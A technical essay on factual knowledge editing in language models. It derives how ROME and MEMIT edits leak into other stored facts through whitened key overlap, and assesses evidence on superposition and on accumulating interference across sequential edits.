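Whitening is a transformation that shrinks the directions in which many keys are large and stretches those in which few are, until the keys as a whole are spread equally in every direction. Editing either of two facts leaves the other unchanged when their whitened keys are orthogonal.

The angle between the original keys is therefore a poor guide to interference. For instance, if all the keys in a layer share a large component, the angle between any two of them is small. Whitening shrinks that component, so the coefficients can be close to zero even when the angles are small.

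### Two examples in a plane

A memory with three keys and two dimensions is small enough to work out by hand. Let the keys have length one and point 120 degrees apart:

$$k_1 = (1, 0), \quad k_2 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right), \quad k_3 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2}, -\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right).$$

Adding up the products $k k^T$ gives $C = \tfrac{3}{2} I$, where $I$ is the identity matrix, so whitening only changes the lengths of the keys. The dot product of any two keys is −0.5, and

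$$p(1,2) = p(1,3) = \frac{\tfrac{2}{3} \cdot (-0.5)}{\tfrac{2}{3} \cdot 1} = -0.5 .$$

An edit to one fact thus moves each of the other two by half as much in the opposite direction. No formula could leave both of them unchanged, because the three keys add up to zero, so the values that any matrix returns for them must also add up to zero. If one value changes by $r$, the changes in the other two must add up to $-r$. ROME splits this change equally, which keeps the total squared change in those two values as low as possible, at $0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5$ times the squared length of $r$. Leaving one of them untouched would put the whole change on the other and double the total.

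Now take only two keys, $k_1 = (1, 0)$ and $k_2 = (0.8, 0.6)$. They point in similar directions, with a cosine of 0.8. In Kohonen's simple memory, recalling one datum would also return 80 percent of the other. For ROME,

$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 1.64 & 0.48 \\ 0.48 & 0.36 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad C^{-1}k_1 = \left(1, -\tfrac{4}{3}\right),$$

and the dot product of $C^{-1}k_1$ with $k_2$ is $0.8 - 0.8 = 0$. The coefficient is zero, so ROME can change either fact without affecting the other. The unavoidable leak in the first example comes from having three keys in two dimensions, since correlation alone caused none here.

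This agrees with Elhage and colleagues' definition, under which a representation is in superposition if $W^T W$ has no inverse. $W^T W$ has no inverse when the directions are linearly dependent, as they always are when they outnumber the dimensions. Two directions that are correlated but linearly independent are not in superposition under this definition.

Correlation between keys can still lead to unwanted changes. To separate the two similar keys, the edit has to respond strongly to the small difference between them. It protects only the kinds of keys used to calculate $C$, so the output for a third key $(0, 1)$ that wasn't included would move by $-\tfrac{4}{3}r$, which is more than the edited fact moves.

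### Why too many keys make leaks unavoidable

The pattern in the two examples holds for any number of keys. The following proof is this reference's own derivation, and so are the calculations based on it. Let $K$ contain $N$ keys that together span all $d$ dimensions, and define

$$H = K^T C^{-1} K .$$

The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is $H_{ij} = k_i^T C^{-1} k_j$, so the overlap coefficient is $p(i,j) = H_{ij} / H_{ii}$. Since $KK^T = C$, multiplying $H$ by itself gives back $H$:

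$$H^2 = K^T C^{-1} (K K^T)\, C^{-1} K = K^T C^{-1} K = H .$$

A symmetric matrix with this property is a projection. Written out for one diagonal entry, $H^2 = H$ states that $H_{ii} = \sum_j H_{ij}^2$. Dividing both sides by $H_{ii}^2$ turns the right side into a sum of squared overlap coefficients. One of these is $p(i,i) = 1$, the effect of the edit on its own key. Taking it out leaves

$$\sum_{j \neq i} p(i,j)^2 = \frac{1}{H_{ii}} - 1 .$$

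The total squared leak of an edit therefore depends only on $H_{ii}$, which lies between 0 and 1. The diagonal entries of $H$ add up to the trace of $C^{-1}KK^T$. This matrix is the $d \times d$ identity, so the entries add up to $d$ and their average is $d/N$.

With as many independent keys as dimensions, every $H_{ii}$ is 1 and edits don't leak. Each additional key lowers the average $H_{ii}$. If all keys have the same $H_{ii}$, the total squared leak of each edit is $N/d - 1$. If they differ, the average of this total over all keys is higher, because the extra leak from keys in crowded directions outweighs the reduction from keys in sparse ones. For the three keys in a plane, each $H_{ii}$ is 2/3 and the total is 1/2, as calculated above.

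Suppose GPT-2 XL, whose keys have 6,400 dimensions, stores 100,000 facts whose keys have equal $H_{ii}$. The squared coefficients for one edit then sum to $100{,}000 / 6{,}400 - 1$, or about 14.6, so a typical coefficient is about 0.012 in size. Each of the other facts would typically move by only about 1 percent of the edit, but their squared changes would add up to almost 15 times the squared size of the edit.

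Elhage and colleagues define a similar quantity, the "dimensionality" of a feature, which measures what fraction of a dimension the feature has to itself:

$$D_i = \frac{\lVert W_i \rVert^2}{\sum_j (\hat{W}_i \cdot W_j)^2},$$

where $\hat{W}_i$ is $W_i$ rescaled to length one. For three features arranged as a triangle this is also 2/3. The two measures differ when directions are correlated but independent. For the two keys with a cosine of 0.8, $D_i$ is about 0.61, while $H_{ii}$ is 1, because ROME can correct for that kind of overlap.

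### What no exact edit can improve on

ROME already achieves the smallest possible total. Let $\Delta$ be any change to the matrix that gives the edited fact exactly the wanted change, so that $\Delta k_i = r$. The total squared change over all stored keys, including the edited one, is $\lVert \Delta K \rVert^2$, which equals $\lVert \Delta C^{1/2} \rVert^2$. Writing $r$ as $(\Delta C^{1/2})(C^{-1/2}k_i)$ and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

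$$\lVert r \rVert^2 \leq \lVert \Delta K \rVert^2 \, H_{ii}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \lVert \Delta K \rVert^2 \geq \frac{\lVert r \rVert^2}{H_{ii}} .$$

ROME's total damage by this measure is exactly $\lVert r \rVert^2 / H_{ii}$, the minimum for any exact edit of the same matrix with the same key and new value.

An editor could still protect some facts better by letting others move more, because every key counts equally in the total. The editor could also accept an inexact edit, find a smaller change $r$ that still produces the new answer, or change something other than this matrix.

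The total also doesn't determine which facts move. Suppose a two-dimensional memory holds the key $(1, 0)$ twice, for two subjects, and the key $(0, 1)$ once. An edit to one of the identical keys has a total squared leak of 1, all of which falls on the other identical key. If the keys were spread more evenly, many facts would each move a little. Correlation between keys therefore affects where the leak goes, even though it doesn't cause the leak by itself.

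Hu and colleagues interpret a nonzero coefficient as a sign that facts are in superposition with each other, but this interpretation depends on which keys $K$ includes. They estimate $C$ from Wikipedia text, so it reflects every kind of token the layer processes, including punctuation and common words. A layer could have enough dimensions to keep all its facts independent and still have nonzero coefficients, because ROME also limits changes to how the layer processes ordinary text. In that case, a different edit could leave the other facts exactly as they were, but it would disturb other text more. The coefficients measured in real models show that ROME's edits affect other facts, but they aren't enough to show that the facts alone outnumber the dimensions.

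### MEMIT's softer constraint

MEMIT gives up the requirement that the edited key return exactly the new value. The MEMIT paper by Meng and colleagues treats the new facts as additional entries in the memory and minimizes the squared error over old and new entries together. Let $K_1$ and $M_1$ contain the new keys and values, and $K_0$ and $M_0$ the old ones. With $C_0 = K_0K_0^T$, the best matrix $W_0 + \Delta$ satisfies

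$$(W_0 + \Delta)(K_1K_1^T + C_0) = M_1K_1^T + M_0K_0^T .$$

The original matrix satisfies $W_0C_0 = M_0K_0^T$. Subtracting this and solving for the change gives the batch formula

$$\Delta = R\,K_1^T (C_0 + K_1K_1^T)^{-1}, \qquad R = M_1 - W_0K_1, \qquad C_0 \approx \lambda\, \mathbb{E}[kk^T] .$$

$R$ holds the wanted change for each new fact. The expectation is an average over sampled keys. The factor $\lambda$ stands in for the number of old entries and sets their weight relative to the new ones. Meng and colleagues give 15,000 as a typical value for $\lambda$, and *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (2024) uses that value for GPT-J but 4,000 for a LLaMA model. ROME has no such setting because the scale of $C$ cancels out.

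For a single edit with key $k_i$, the effect of the softer constraint is easy to calculate. With $h = k_i^T C_0^{-1} k_i$, the formula simplifies to

$$\Delta = \frac{h}{1+h} \cdot \frac{r\,(C_0^{-1}k_i)^T}{h},$$

which is ROME's change multiplied by $h/(1+h)$. The edited fact gets only this fraction of the wanted change, and the leak to every other fact shrinks by the same fraction. In the example with three keys, where $h$ is 2/3, the edited value would move by 40 percent of the wanted change and the other two by 20 percent each. The ratio between the leak and the achieved change is still 0.5. For one edit in one layer, MEMIT thus reduces interference only by making the edit weaker.

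The experiments fit this. Gupta and colleagues used MEMIT and a more stable version of ROME to make 1,000 separate CounterFact edits in a single layer. The two methods had almost identical results in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. In Llama 2 7B, MEMIT gave the new answer for 91.7 percent of paraphrases, compared with 96.7 percent for ROME. But for neighboring subjects, the right answer remained more probable than the new one in 82.8 percent of cases with MEMIT, compared with 80.8 percent with ROME.

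The more distinctive the key, the less the edit is weakened. The average of $h$ over the sampled keys is the number of dimensions divided by $\lambda$. For GPT-J, whose keys have 16,384 dimensions, this is about 1.1, so an edit to an average key would achieve just over half of the intended change. The near-perfect GPT-J results suggest that the keys of named subjects are more distinctive than average, or that part of the change is usually enough. A distinctive key also leaks less relative to the size of the edit, which would help explain why single edits with ROME do so little harm.

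With several edits at once, the term $K_1K_1^T$ takes account of the overlap between the new facts, so that the formula chooses all their changes together. Gupta and colleagues also derived an exact version for batches, which they call EMMET:

$$\Delta = R\,(K_1^T C_0^{-1} K_1)^{-1} K_1^T C_0^{-1} .$$

For one fact, this is ROME's formula. In a batch, every edited key gets exactly its new value if the keys are independent. If two keys are nearly identical but should return different values, the change to the matrix has to be very large. This is probably one reason Gupta and colleagues found the matrix in parentheses numerically unstable to invert. They stabilized it by adding 0.1 to each diagonal entry, which makes the edits slightly inexact again.

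MEMIT also normally divides an edit among several layers, which can reduce interference in a way the softer constraint cannot. If six layers each make a sixth of the change, another fact moves by the average of its six overlap coefficients times $r$. This doesn't help if the coefficients are the same in all six layers, but if their signs are unrelated, they partly cancel and the other fact typically moves about 40 percent as much as it would with a one-layer edit. When Gupta and colleagues limited MEMIT to one layer, it handled batches of up to 1,024 facts in GPT-2 XL and 4,096 in GPT-J. Beyond those sizes, using several layers worked better. In Llama 2 7B, the limit was 256 facts, and spreading the edits across layers did not help.

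Results from repeated editing combine both effects. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* found that when edits were made one at a time in GPT-J, MEMIT's succeeded less often than ROME's, but the model forgot almost three times fewer of MEMIT's edits.

### Whether later layers absorb small shifts

The algebra describes only the output of one matrix. A fact's answer changes only if the shift persists through the remaining layers and is large enough to make a different word score highest. Many small shifts probably have no visible effect. The toy networks filter out small errors with a bias and a ReLU, and later MLP layers could do the same. The memories that Nichani and colleagues studied tolerate errors because only the highest score counts. Patrawala and colleagues found that layers adjust when the previous layer's contribution changes, which suggests that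 the next layer might cancel part of a shift.

Tests of edited models are broadly consistent with this. In the ROME paper by Meng and colleagues, the true answer for neighboring subjects in GPT-2 Large was ahead in 75.7 percent of cases before an edit and 73.4 percent after it, so a single edit reversed few answers on balance. In the MEMIT paper by Meng and colleagues, GPT-J's accuracy on unrelated facts was 27.0 percent originally and 26.6 percent after 10,000 zsRE facts were edited at once. The answers hardly changed, even though leaks from that many edits must have shifted the values of a great many other facts. But zsRE is a weak test of such damage, since it checks random facts.

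Both tests measure only whether an answer is right or ranks ahead of another, so they would miss a shift that made the model less confident without changing its answer. The coefficient gives the leak as a fraction of the edit, so a larger edit leaks more. Holmov and colleagues found that after ROME edited a layer in GPT-2 XL, that layer contributed about 35 times as much to the answer as before. A leak of 1.2 percent of that change would be roughly 40 percent of the layer's normal contribution. This may still be harmless, since a single layer normally contributes little.

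A direct test would add a shift of known size to one fact's value and follow it through the later layers. The closest evidence comes from Hu and colleagues, who used ROME to edit GPT-J repeatedly and recorded its confidence in unrelated facts. Its confidence in the right answers declined with successive edits until it no longer gave them. If later layers had completely removed the shifts caused by the edits, confidence should have stayed the same. It seems more likely that part of each shift gets through, and that the model keeps giving the right answer until the accumulated shifts exceed that answer's lead over the alternatives.

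## How much stored facts overlap in real models

Editing one fact would hardly disturb another if their overlap coefficient $p$ were 0.01, but at 0.9 it would be almost impossible to change one without the other. Both cases are mathematically possible, so Hu and colleagues measured the coefficients in 11 models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama 3.1 8B. They found overlap in every layer of every model, with most coefficients close to zero and a few close to one. This shows that ROME's edits affect other facts, but it is weaker evidence for superposition than Hu and colleagues claim, because facts can overlap for other reasons.

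### 128 facts in 11 models

Hu and colleagues drew 128 facts at random from the CounterFact facts that all 11 models complete correctly. They ran the prompts through each model and saved the key at the last token of the subject's name in every layer. They computed the covariance matrix $C$ from keys for Wikipedia text, as ROME does. They then calculated $p$ for every ordered pair of distinct facts, which gives 128 × 127 = 16,256 coefficients per layer.

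These values would all be zero if edits didn't leak, but every layer had scattered nonzero ones. Their distribution was centered on zero, with a tall peak and long tails. Hu and colleagues describe this shape by its kurtosis, which is the average fourth power of the distance from the mean, divided by the square of the variance. Kurtosis is 3 for a normal distribution and much higher when a few extreme values account for most of the variance.

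"Knowledge in Superposition" treats higher kurtosis as a sign of weaker superposition. In eight models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 2 families, kurtosis tended to rise with model size, which the paper attributes to the greater capacity of larger models. Kurtosis was also higher in earlier layers than in later ones. The paper suggests this is because early layers process syntactic features, which are active often, while later layers process rarer features that can share directions with less interference, as in the toy models of Elhage and colleagues.

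They also measured the angles between keys in the last layer of Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B. The angles clustered around 90 degrees only after whitening.

### Names with the same ending

For four of the models, Hu and colleagues list the 20 highest coefficients in layer 0, the lowest layer. The table gives some of them. In each cell, the left number is the share of an edit to the first subject that reaches the second, and the right number is the share in the other direction. A ≤ marks a value outside the top 20, for which only an upper limit is known.

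| Pair of subjects | GPT-2 Small | GPT-2 Large | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vladimir Mayakovsky, Vladimir Bukovsky | 0.98, 0.87 | 0.94, 0.95 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| Patrick Rambaud, Pierre Trabaud | 0.97, 0.90 | 0.96, 0.97 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| Mac OS X 10.1, Windows 8.1 | 0.94, 0.82 | 0.87, 0.71 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| Internet Explorer 5, Microsoft Internet Explorer 6 | 0.71, ≤0.61 | 0.50, 0.68 | ≤0.07, ≤0.07 |
| Windows 2000, Honda S2000 | ≤0.61, ≤0.61 | ≤0.35, 0.41 | 0.13, ≤0.07 |

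In GPT-J, seven pairs have a coefficient of 1.00 in both directions, and the next value on the list is 0.13. Both coefficients can equal one only if the two whitened keys are identical, so apart from rounding, each pair shares a single key. Hu and colleagues conclude that editing this layer to make French the native language of the poet Mayakovsky would also make the model give French for the dissident Bukovsky. They attribute such overlaps to a close relation between the facts, since both men were native speakers of Russian.

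One of the seven pairs has a trivial explanation. Its two prompts begin "University of Washington is based in" and "University of Washington is located in". They are identical through the end of the name, so the model must compute the same key there.

In each of the other six pairs, the two names end in the same letters or digits, and probably in the same token. GPT-J is generally understood to run the attention and the MLP of each layer in parallel, so the MLP does not receive what attention adds in that layer. In layer 0, the MLP's input would then depend only on the current token, so any two names with the same last token would have identical keys in that layer, whatever came before it.

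The rest of the list also fits this explanation better than a relation between facts. Internet Explorer 5 and 6, Windows 95 and Windows 2000, and the Nokia N70 and N80 phones are pairs of closely related products, but the names in each pair end differently, and their coefficients in GPT-J are at most 0.07. The highest coefficients below 1.00 are for Windows 2000 with the Honda S2000, and for the video game Final Fantasy X with the Honda CBX motorcycle. The subjects in each of these pairs have little in common except how their names end. In GPT-2, attention runs before the MLP and can bring in earlier parts of the name, which would explain why its highest coefficients are mostly a little below one.

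This is an inference from the tables, and it depends on that description of GPT-J's design and how the model splits these names into tokens. If it is right, the most striking overlaps in GPT-J are not evidence of how the model stores facts. Hu and colleagues take the drop from 1.00 to 0.13 as a sign that larger models make finer distinctions, but a layer that gives Mayakovsky and Bukovsky the same key does not distinguish between them at all. Editing methods also don't usually change layer 0. ROME edits layer 5 of GPT-J (the sixth layer, since this numbering starts at 0), and by then attention in several earlier layers has been able to bring information from the rest of the name to its last token. A list of the highest coefficients in that layer would be more useful.

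### Kurtosis, width and angles

Kurtosis depends only on how the extreme coefficients compare with the rest, not on how large the coefficients are overall. Halving every coefficient in a layer would halve the leakage from every edit but leave the kurtosis unchanged.

This matters for the trend with model size, because a wider model would have smaller coefficients even if training did nothing to separate its facts. Whitened keys that point in random directions in $d$ dimensions typically have coefficients of about $1/\sqrt{d}$, which is 0.018 for GPT-2 Small (3,072-dimensional keys) and 0.008 for GPT-J (16,384-dimensional keys).

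If the keys were random, the kurtosis would be about 3 at any width. It rises when a few coefficients stay high while the rest shrink. Suppose 14 of the 16,256 coefficients are 1, as in GPT-J's layer 0, and the others are normally distributed around zero. The kurtosis is about 540 if the others have a standard deviation of 0.02, and about 930 if they have a standard deviation of 0.01. It increases because the other coefficients are smaller, while the 14 high ones stay the same. Most of those 14 may result from shared tokens. Shared tokens could also contribute to the higher kurtosis in early layers, where a key still depends heavily on the last token.

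Width still matters to an editor, because smaller coefficients mean that an edit leaks less into other facts. But smaller coefficients don't show that larger models have learned to keep facts apart. A better test of that would compare the average squared coefficient with its value for random keys of the same dimension.

After whitening, one would also expect angles near 90 degrees between keys, whether or not training pushed the model to store facts orthogonally. Whitening removes the components that most keys share, and most pairs of random directions in thousands of dimensions are nearly at right angles.

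Chance is less likely to explain the long tails. In GPT-J, a coefficient of 0.07 is about nine times the typical size for random keys, so chance would practically never produce one among 16,256 pairs. Some keys are therefore more similar than random ones, and the sample may miss the largest overlaps. Hu and colleagues chose 128 facts because the shape of the distribution had settled by that number, but a model stores far more facts, and the one most similar to a given fact is unlikely to be among 127 others drawn at random.

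### Shared features are not superposition

Two keys can also be similar because their subjects have a property in common. Suppose a layer has separate, orthogonal directions for "Russian", "poet" and "dissident", and that after whitening the keys are

$$\tilde{k}_{\text{Mayakovsky}} = (1, 1, 0), \qquad \tilde{k}_{\text{Bukovsky}} = (1, 0, 1).$$

The dot product is 1 and each key has a squared length of 2, so $p$ is 0.5 in both directions. An edit to Mayakovsky would move Bukovsky's value half as far as Mayakovsky's. The facts overlap because both men are Russian, even though the layer has three features and three dimensions, with no superposition of features.

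Superposition would produce overlap even between subjects that have nothing in common. A nonzero $p$ could come from superposition or from something the subjects share, and the highest values that Hu and colleagues list all involve subjects whose names have similar endings or that are obviously related.

A single edit leaks equally whether the overlap comes from superposition or from a shared feature, but the cause affects what might help. More dimensions should reduce superposition, but the representations of two Russ people would still share a feature for nationality in a larger model. Removing a shared feature might also be undesirable, since it may be what lets a model apply the same knowledge to similar cases. *TANSAR* (Abdulla, Mahmud and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about an external memory that supplies edited facts to a language model. The memory's keys come from a text encoder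 that gives related facts similar vectors, which lets the memory recognize a paraphrase but also causes crosstalk.

### Stable under rewording, distinct from everything else

The same conflict arises inside a model. An edit to a fact about Slovenia should also apply when a prompt says "Republic of Slovenia", but not when it names another country. The keys for the two names should therefore be similar to each other and different from the keys for other countries. *Keys to Robust Edits* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) argues that the keys in real models meet neither requirement.

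They express the two requirements as limits on the whitened similarity $k^T C^{-1} k_*$ between any key $k$ and the edited key $k_*$. In simplified form, these are

$$k_s^T C^{-1} k_* \geq \frac{a}{\lVert v_* \rVert}, \qquad \left| k_o^T C^{-1} k_* \right| \leq \frac{b}{\lVert v_* \rVert},$$

where $k_s$ is any key for the same subject, $k_o$ is any key for an unrelated one, and $v_*$ is the new value. The number $a$ grows with the lead that the new answer has to gain over the old one, and $b$ grows with the lead of the unrelated fact's own answer. A larger new value makes it easier for the edit to reach paraphrases, but by the same factor it lowers the similarity at which an unrelated fact is at risk. An editor therefore can't solve the problem by making the edit stronger. It needs a real gap between the two groups of keys. The derivation assumes that a single attention layer connects the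 edited layer to the output, so the limits are a guide to the conflict and not exact thresholds.

Yan and colleagues tested how stable keys are by collecting them from layer 5 of Llama 2 7B for 100 CounterFact samples. They divided each similarity by the subject's similarity with itself, which puts it on the same scale as $p$. Rewording the subject's name generally lowered the similarity from 1.0 to less than 0.4, and sometimes to the level of random keys. Shuffling the name's tokens had a similar effect. After they added 512 tokens of unrelated text to the prompt, the similarity was between 0.2 and 0.9.

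The success rates of ROME's edits fell in the same order: 100 percent for the original prompts, 89.8 percent for prompts with added text, 61 percent for reworded names and 13 percent for shuffled names. The last result matters least because a shuffled name such as "ia Sloven" is no longer a name, so there is little reason to expect an edit to carry over to it. The result for reworded names is more informative. If edits often succeed where the similarity is below 0.4, then a fraction of the intended change is often enough to produce the new answer, and an edit could also change answers about other subjects with coefficients of a few tenths.

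Yan and colleagues searched about 80 million tokens of Wikipedia text for the keys most similar to each CounterFact subject's key, leaving out passages that ended in the subject's own token. The closest matches included a passage ending in "Kobe" for Michael Jordan, one ending in "Toyota Celica" for the BMW Z3, and one about a county in China for East China Normal University. This search is more likely than a random sample to find the worst overlaps. But most of these matches share an obvious property with the subject, so they look more like shared features than superposition.

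The evidence that no gap exists between the two groups is incomplete. Yan and colleagues normalized the similarities for reworded names but not those for unrelated passages, so the two sets of numbers can't be compared directly. ROME also left 96.1 percent of the related facts in their specificity test intact. The close matches from Wikipedia may be too rare to appear in such a test, or a single edit may not shift them enough to change an answer. The data clearly show that keys vary too much with wording, but it is less clear how often this forces an editor to choose between making an edit work for paraphrases and leaving other facts unchanged.

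### Whether overlap predicts damage

The coefficient is useful only if the facts with high values are the ones that an edit damages. The simplest case is two facts about the same subject, because their keys depend almost entirely on the subject's name. Duan, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters*, used MEMIT to make two edits to GPT-J. When both edits were about the same subject, the cosine similarity between their keys was close to 1, and the earlier edit succeeded much less often than when the subjects differed.

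*MEMIT-Merge* (2025) isolates this effect by comparing two sets of edits that are identical except that one uses the same subject name throughout. With different subjects, batch size barely affected the success rate. With a single subject, the rate dropped sharply at two edits and fell below 50 percent at ten. This follows from MEMIT's formula, in which each key can return only one value. If ten edits assign different values to the same key, the matrix's output for that key moves toward their average. These experiments confirm the formula's prediction when edits share a key, but they don't show whether intermediate overlap predicts intermediate damage.

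Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026), in *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos*, tested this for a wide range of facts. They measured the cosine between two facts' residual-stream vectors instead of $p$, taking the vectors at the last subject token, just after the layers that editors usually change. For each of three models, they chose 1,000 pairs, each with one fact to edit and one other fact. They made the edits with five methods, including ROME and MEMIT, and recorded how much the other fact's output changed.

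The cosine ranked the pairs more accurately than the similarity of the two facts' gradients did. Its rank correlation was 0.70 to 0.85 with the change in the right answer's log probability and 0.80 to 0.92 with the overall change in the model's output scores, compared with 0.31 to 0.60 and 0.39 to 0.69 for gradient similarity. However, Baser and colleagues had selected the pairs to cover a broad range of damage, which makes a high correlation easier to achieve than with random pairs. They also measured how much outputs changed, not how many answers became wrong.

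In *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) counted the wrong answers that edits caused in GPT-J. They used RippleEdits, a benchmark that lists facts an edit should leave alone, such as an athlete's nationality after a change of team. Averaged over five editing methods, 64.7 percent of these facts went from right to wrong. The researchers compared the facts' keys in the edited layer by cosine similarity, but without whitening. The share of facts that went wrong rose as their keys came closer to the edited key, and rose even more clearly as the keys of the facts to be preserved were packed more closely around them. Huang and colleagues describe both patterns as correlations because they did not vary the overlap themselves.

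They also looked at facts that should change along with the edit. These changed correctly most often when the keys were moderately similar. When the keys were very close but the facts needed different new answers, success could fall again, much as it did in *MEMIT-Merge*.

Two other experiments show that overlap varies by degree, though neither edits an ordinary language model with ROME or MEMIT. *Repeated Shared Access Enables Grokking* (2026) changed one row of a special memory component and checked other facts that use the same part of it. About 5 percent of these facts changed when the cosine between hidden states was below 0.2, 21 percent when it was 0.2 to 0.4, and 50 percent when it was 0.4 to 0.6. Random unrelated facts hardly changed.

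Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) varied the overlap deliberately in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 1.5B on 10,000 invented facts that place made-up locations in real countries. Some locations had names built from parts of real ones, such as "Bergadena", and others were random codes such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". For two intermediate sets, they replaced one or two tokens of each realistic name with code. They measured how similar each set was to real cities inside the model before training, and how far accuracy on known facts outside the training set had fallen from its peak afterward.

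| Invented names | Average cosine with real cities | Fall in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random codes | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| One token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Realistic names | 0.71 | 10.3 |

With a million invented facts, the fall was 39 points for realistic names and no more than 4 for random codes. If the damage came only from a lack of storage capacity, the codes should have done more harm. This is the best evidence here that overlap causes forgetting rather than just accompanying it. But the experiment used fine-tuning, which can change every weight, and compared groups of facts, so it doesn't show which individual facts an edit will damage.

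Kaplan and colleagues also explain why overlap alone would not support such a prediction. In their model of the process, learning a new fact shifts the scores for an old one in proportion to the overlap between their keys. The old answer is lost only if the combined shifts exceed its lead over the next-best answer. A confidently known fact can therefore survive a large overlap, while a weakly known one may be lost after a small one. *Sparsity, Superposition, and Forgetting* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a controlled setting without real data, where strongly represented features resisted forgetting even when they overlapped heavily with others.

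None of these studies tests whether $p$ predicts the damage to individual facts. Whitening should matter for ROME, because its formula can separate two correlated keys that a plain cosine would count as overlapping. Yet plain cosines did well, and it is unclear whether $p$ would do better. A test could edit one fact with ROME, score every other fact by multiplying its $p$ by the size of the edit and dividing by that fact's lead, and check whether this score predicts the lost answers better than cosine does.

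## What happens as edits accumulate

If keys point in random directions, a typical ROME edit in GPT-J moves an unrelated fact by less than 1 percent of the edit's own size. One such shift is too small to notice, but repeated edits change the same matrix and every change stays in it. Hu and colleagues argue that these shifts add up until the model fails, and they call superposition "the fundamental reason" why repeated editing doesn't work. Their arithmetic makes a gradual decline likely, but it less easily explains the collapse that long sequences of edits produce, because GPT-J survives 10,000 edits when MEMIT makes them all at once.

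### Adding up the leaks

ROME computes each edit from the matrix that the previous edits left behind. Suppose edit $i$ has to change the value for key $k_i$ by $\delta_i = v_i - W_{i-1}k_i$. Another fact with key $k_j$ then moves by $p(i,j)\,\delta_i$, where $p$ is the overlap coefficient. After $n$ edits, the total shift is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} p(i,j)\,\delta_i .$$

Hu and colleagues conclude that interference will "accumulate linearly and eventually tend toward infinity". But this is a sum of vectors, which can partly cancel. If every leak has length $s$ and the average cosine between two leaks is $c$, the squared length of the total is

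$$n s^2 \bigl(1 + (n-1)\,c\bigr).$$

When the leaks point in unrelated directions, $c$ is zero and the total grows with the square root of $n$. It grows in proportion to $n$ only when all the leaks point the same way.

GPT-J's keys, for example, have 16,384 dimensions. If the keys were random, a typical leak would be $1/\sqrt{16{,}384}$, or 1/128, of an edit's size. The table gives the total shift of one fact as a multiple of one edit's size.

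| Edits | Unrelated leaks ($c = 0$) | Slightly aligned ($c = 0.01$) | Fully aligned ($c = 1$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.008 |
| 100 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.78 |
| 1,000 | 0.25 | 0.82 | 7.8 |
| 10,000 | 0.78 | 7.9 | 78 |

After 100 edits, the shift is about 8 percent of an edit if the leaks are unrelated and 78 percent if they are aligned. The middle column matters more in practice, because a cosine of 0.01 would be almost impossible to notice between any two edits, but after 10,000 edits it makes the total shift ten times as large as it would be with unrelated leaks.

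The coefficients that Hu and colleagues measured are centered on zero, which counts against strictly linear growth. Even if every edit's value pointed in the same direction, the leaks would cancel because the coefficients are positive as often as negative. A slight common component could still remain. For example, all edited keys belong to names, but ROME's whitening uses keys from every kind of text and may not fully remove what names have in common.

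The distribution also has long tails, so a few edits may cause most of the damage to any one fact. A single edit with a coefficient of 0.5 moves a fact as far as about 4,100 unrelated leaks of 1/128. A fact can therefore disappear abruptly when someone edits a closely related one, even if the typical shift grows slowly.

Hu and colleagues' ROME experiment on GPT-J can't show which of these patterns of growth occurs. They recorded a decline in the model's confidence in unrelated facts, but that confidence is not proportional to the shift in the facts' values, so the decline fits either pattern.

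Measured coefficients suggest that some models should tolerate a moderate number of edits. In *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, Guo, Mao and Guo (2026) used the formula for $p$ to calculate what share of a ROME edit other prompts trigger in LLaDA 8B. The average was about 0.6 for paraphrases of the edited fact and 0.03 for prompts about neighboring subjects. If the leaks are mostly unrelated, a hundred of them add up to about 0.3, half the share that reaches a paraphrase, so most earlier edits should survive a hundred later ones. If the leaks were fully aligned, 20 edits would move a neighboring fact as far as one edit moves a paraphrase.

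### Whether the sum can grow without limit

Another problem with the claim about infinity is that $\delta_i$ depends on the earlier edits. Suppose 100 edits all call for the same change, and every pair of keys has a coefficient of 1/128. The first edit moves the other keys 1/128 of the way to their own targets, so each edit makes a slightly smaller change than the one before. After 100 edits, a fact that nobody has edited will have moved by $1 - (127/128)^{100}$, or 54 percent of the change, instead of 78 percent. However many edits follow, it will never move by more than 100 percent.

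A more general argument, which Hu and colleagues do not make, gives a limit for any set of new values chosen in advance. Suppose some matrix $W^*$ returns the right new value for every edited key. Such a matrix exists whenever the edited keys are linearly independent. ROME always picks the nearest matrix that satisfies the current edit, measuring distance by the total squared change in the outputs for the stored keys $K$. $W^*$ also satisfies that edit, so Pythagoras's theorem gives

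$$\lVert (W_i - W^*)K \rVert^2 = \lVert (W_{i-1} - W^*)K \rVert^2 - \lVert (W_i - W_{i-1})K \rVert^2 .$$

No edit can move the model further from $W^*$, so the total change in the stored outputs is at most twice the change needed to get from the original matrix to $W^*$. The change needed grows only with the square root of the number of edits if the edited keys are nearly orthogonal after whitening, but it can be much larger if similar keys have to return very different values.

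Under these assumptions, interference alone can't make a model's weights explode, because it only adds up fixed leaks. Real editors break the assumption that the new values are chosen in advance. ROME searches for each value by running the model in its current state, which earlier edits may have damaged. In the editor that Guo, Mao and Guo use, the search may change a value by up to three times its current length. If earlier edits have made the current values longer, the next edit and its leaks may also be larger, and this feedback could produce runaway growth.

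### Whether early edits suffer most

The formula also implies that early edits should fail more often than late ones, because each edit receives a leak from every edit made after it. Only the last edit is intact, since nothing follows it. In a sequence of 250 edits, those in the first quarter are followed by an average of 219 others, compared with 31 for those in the last quarter.

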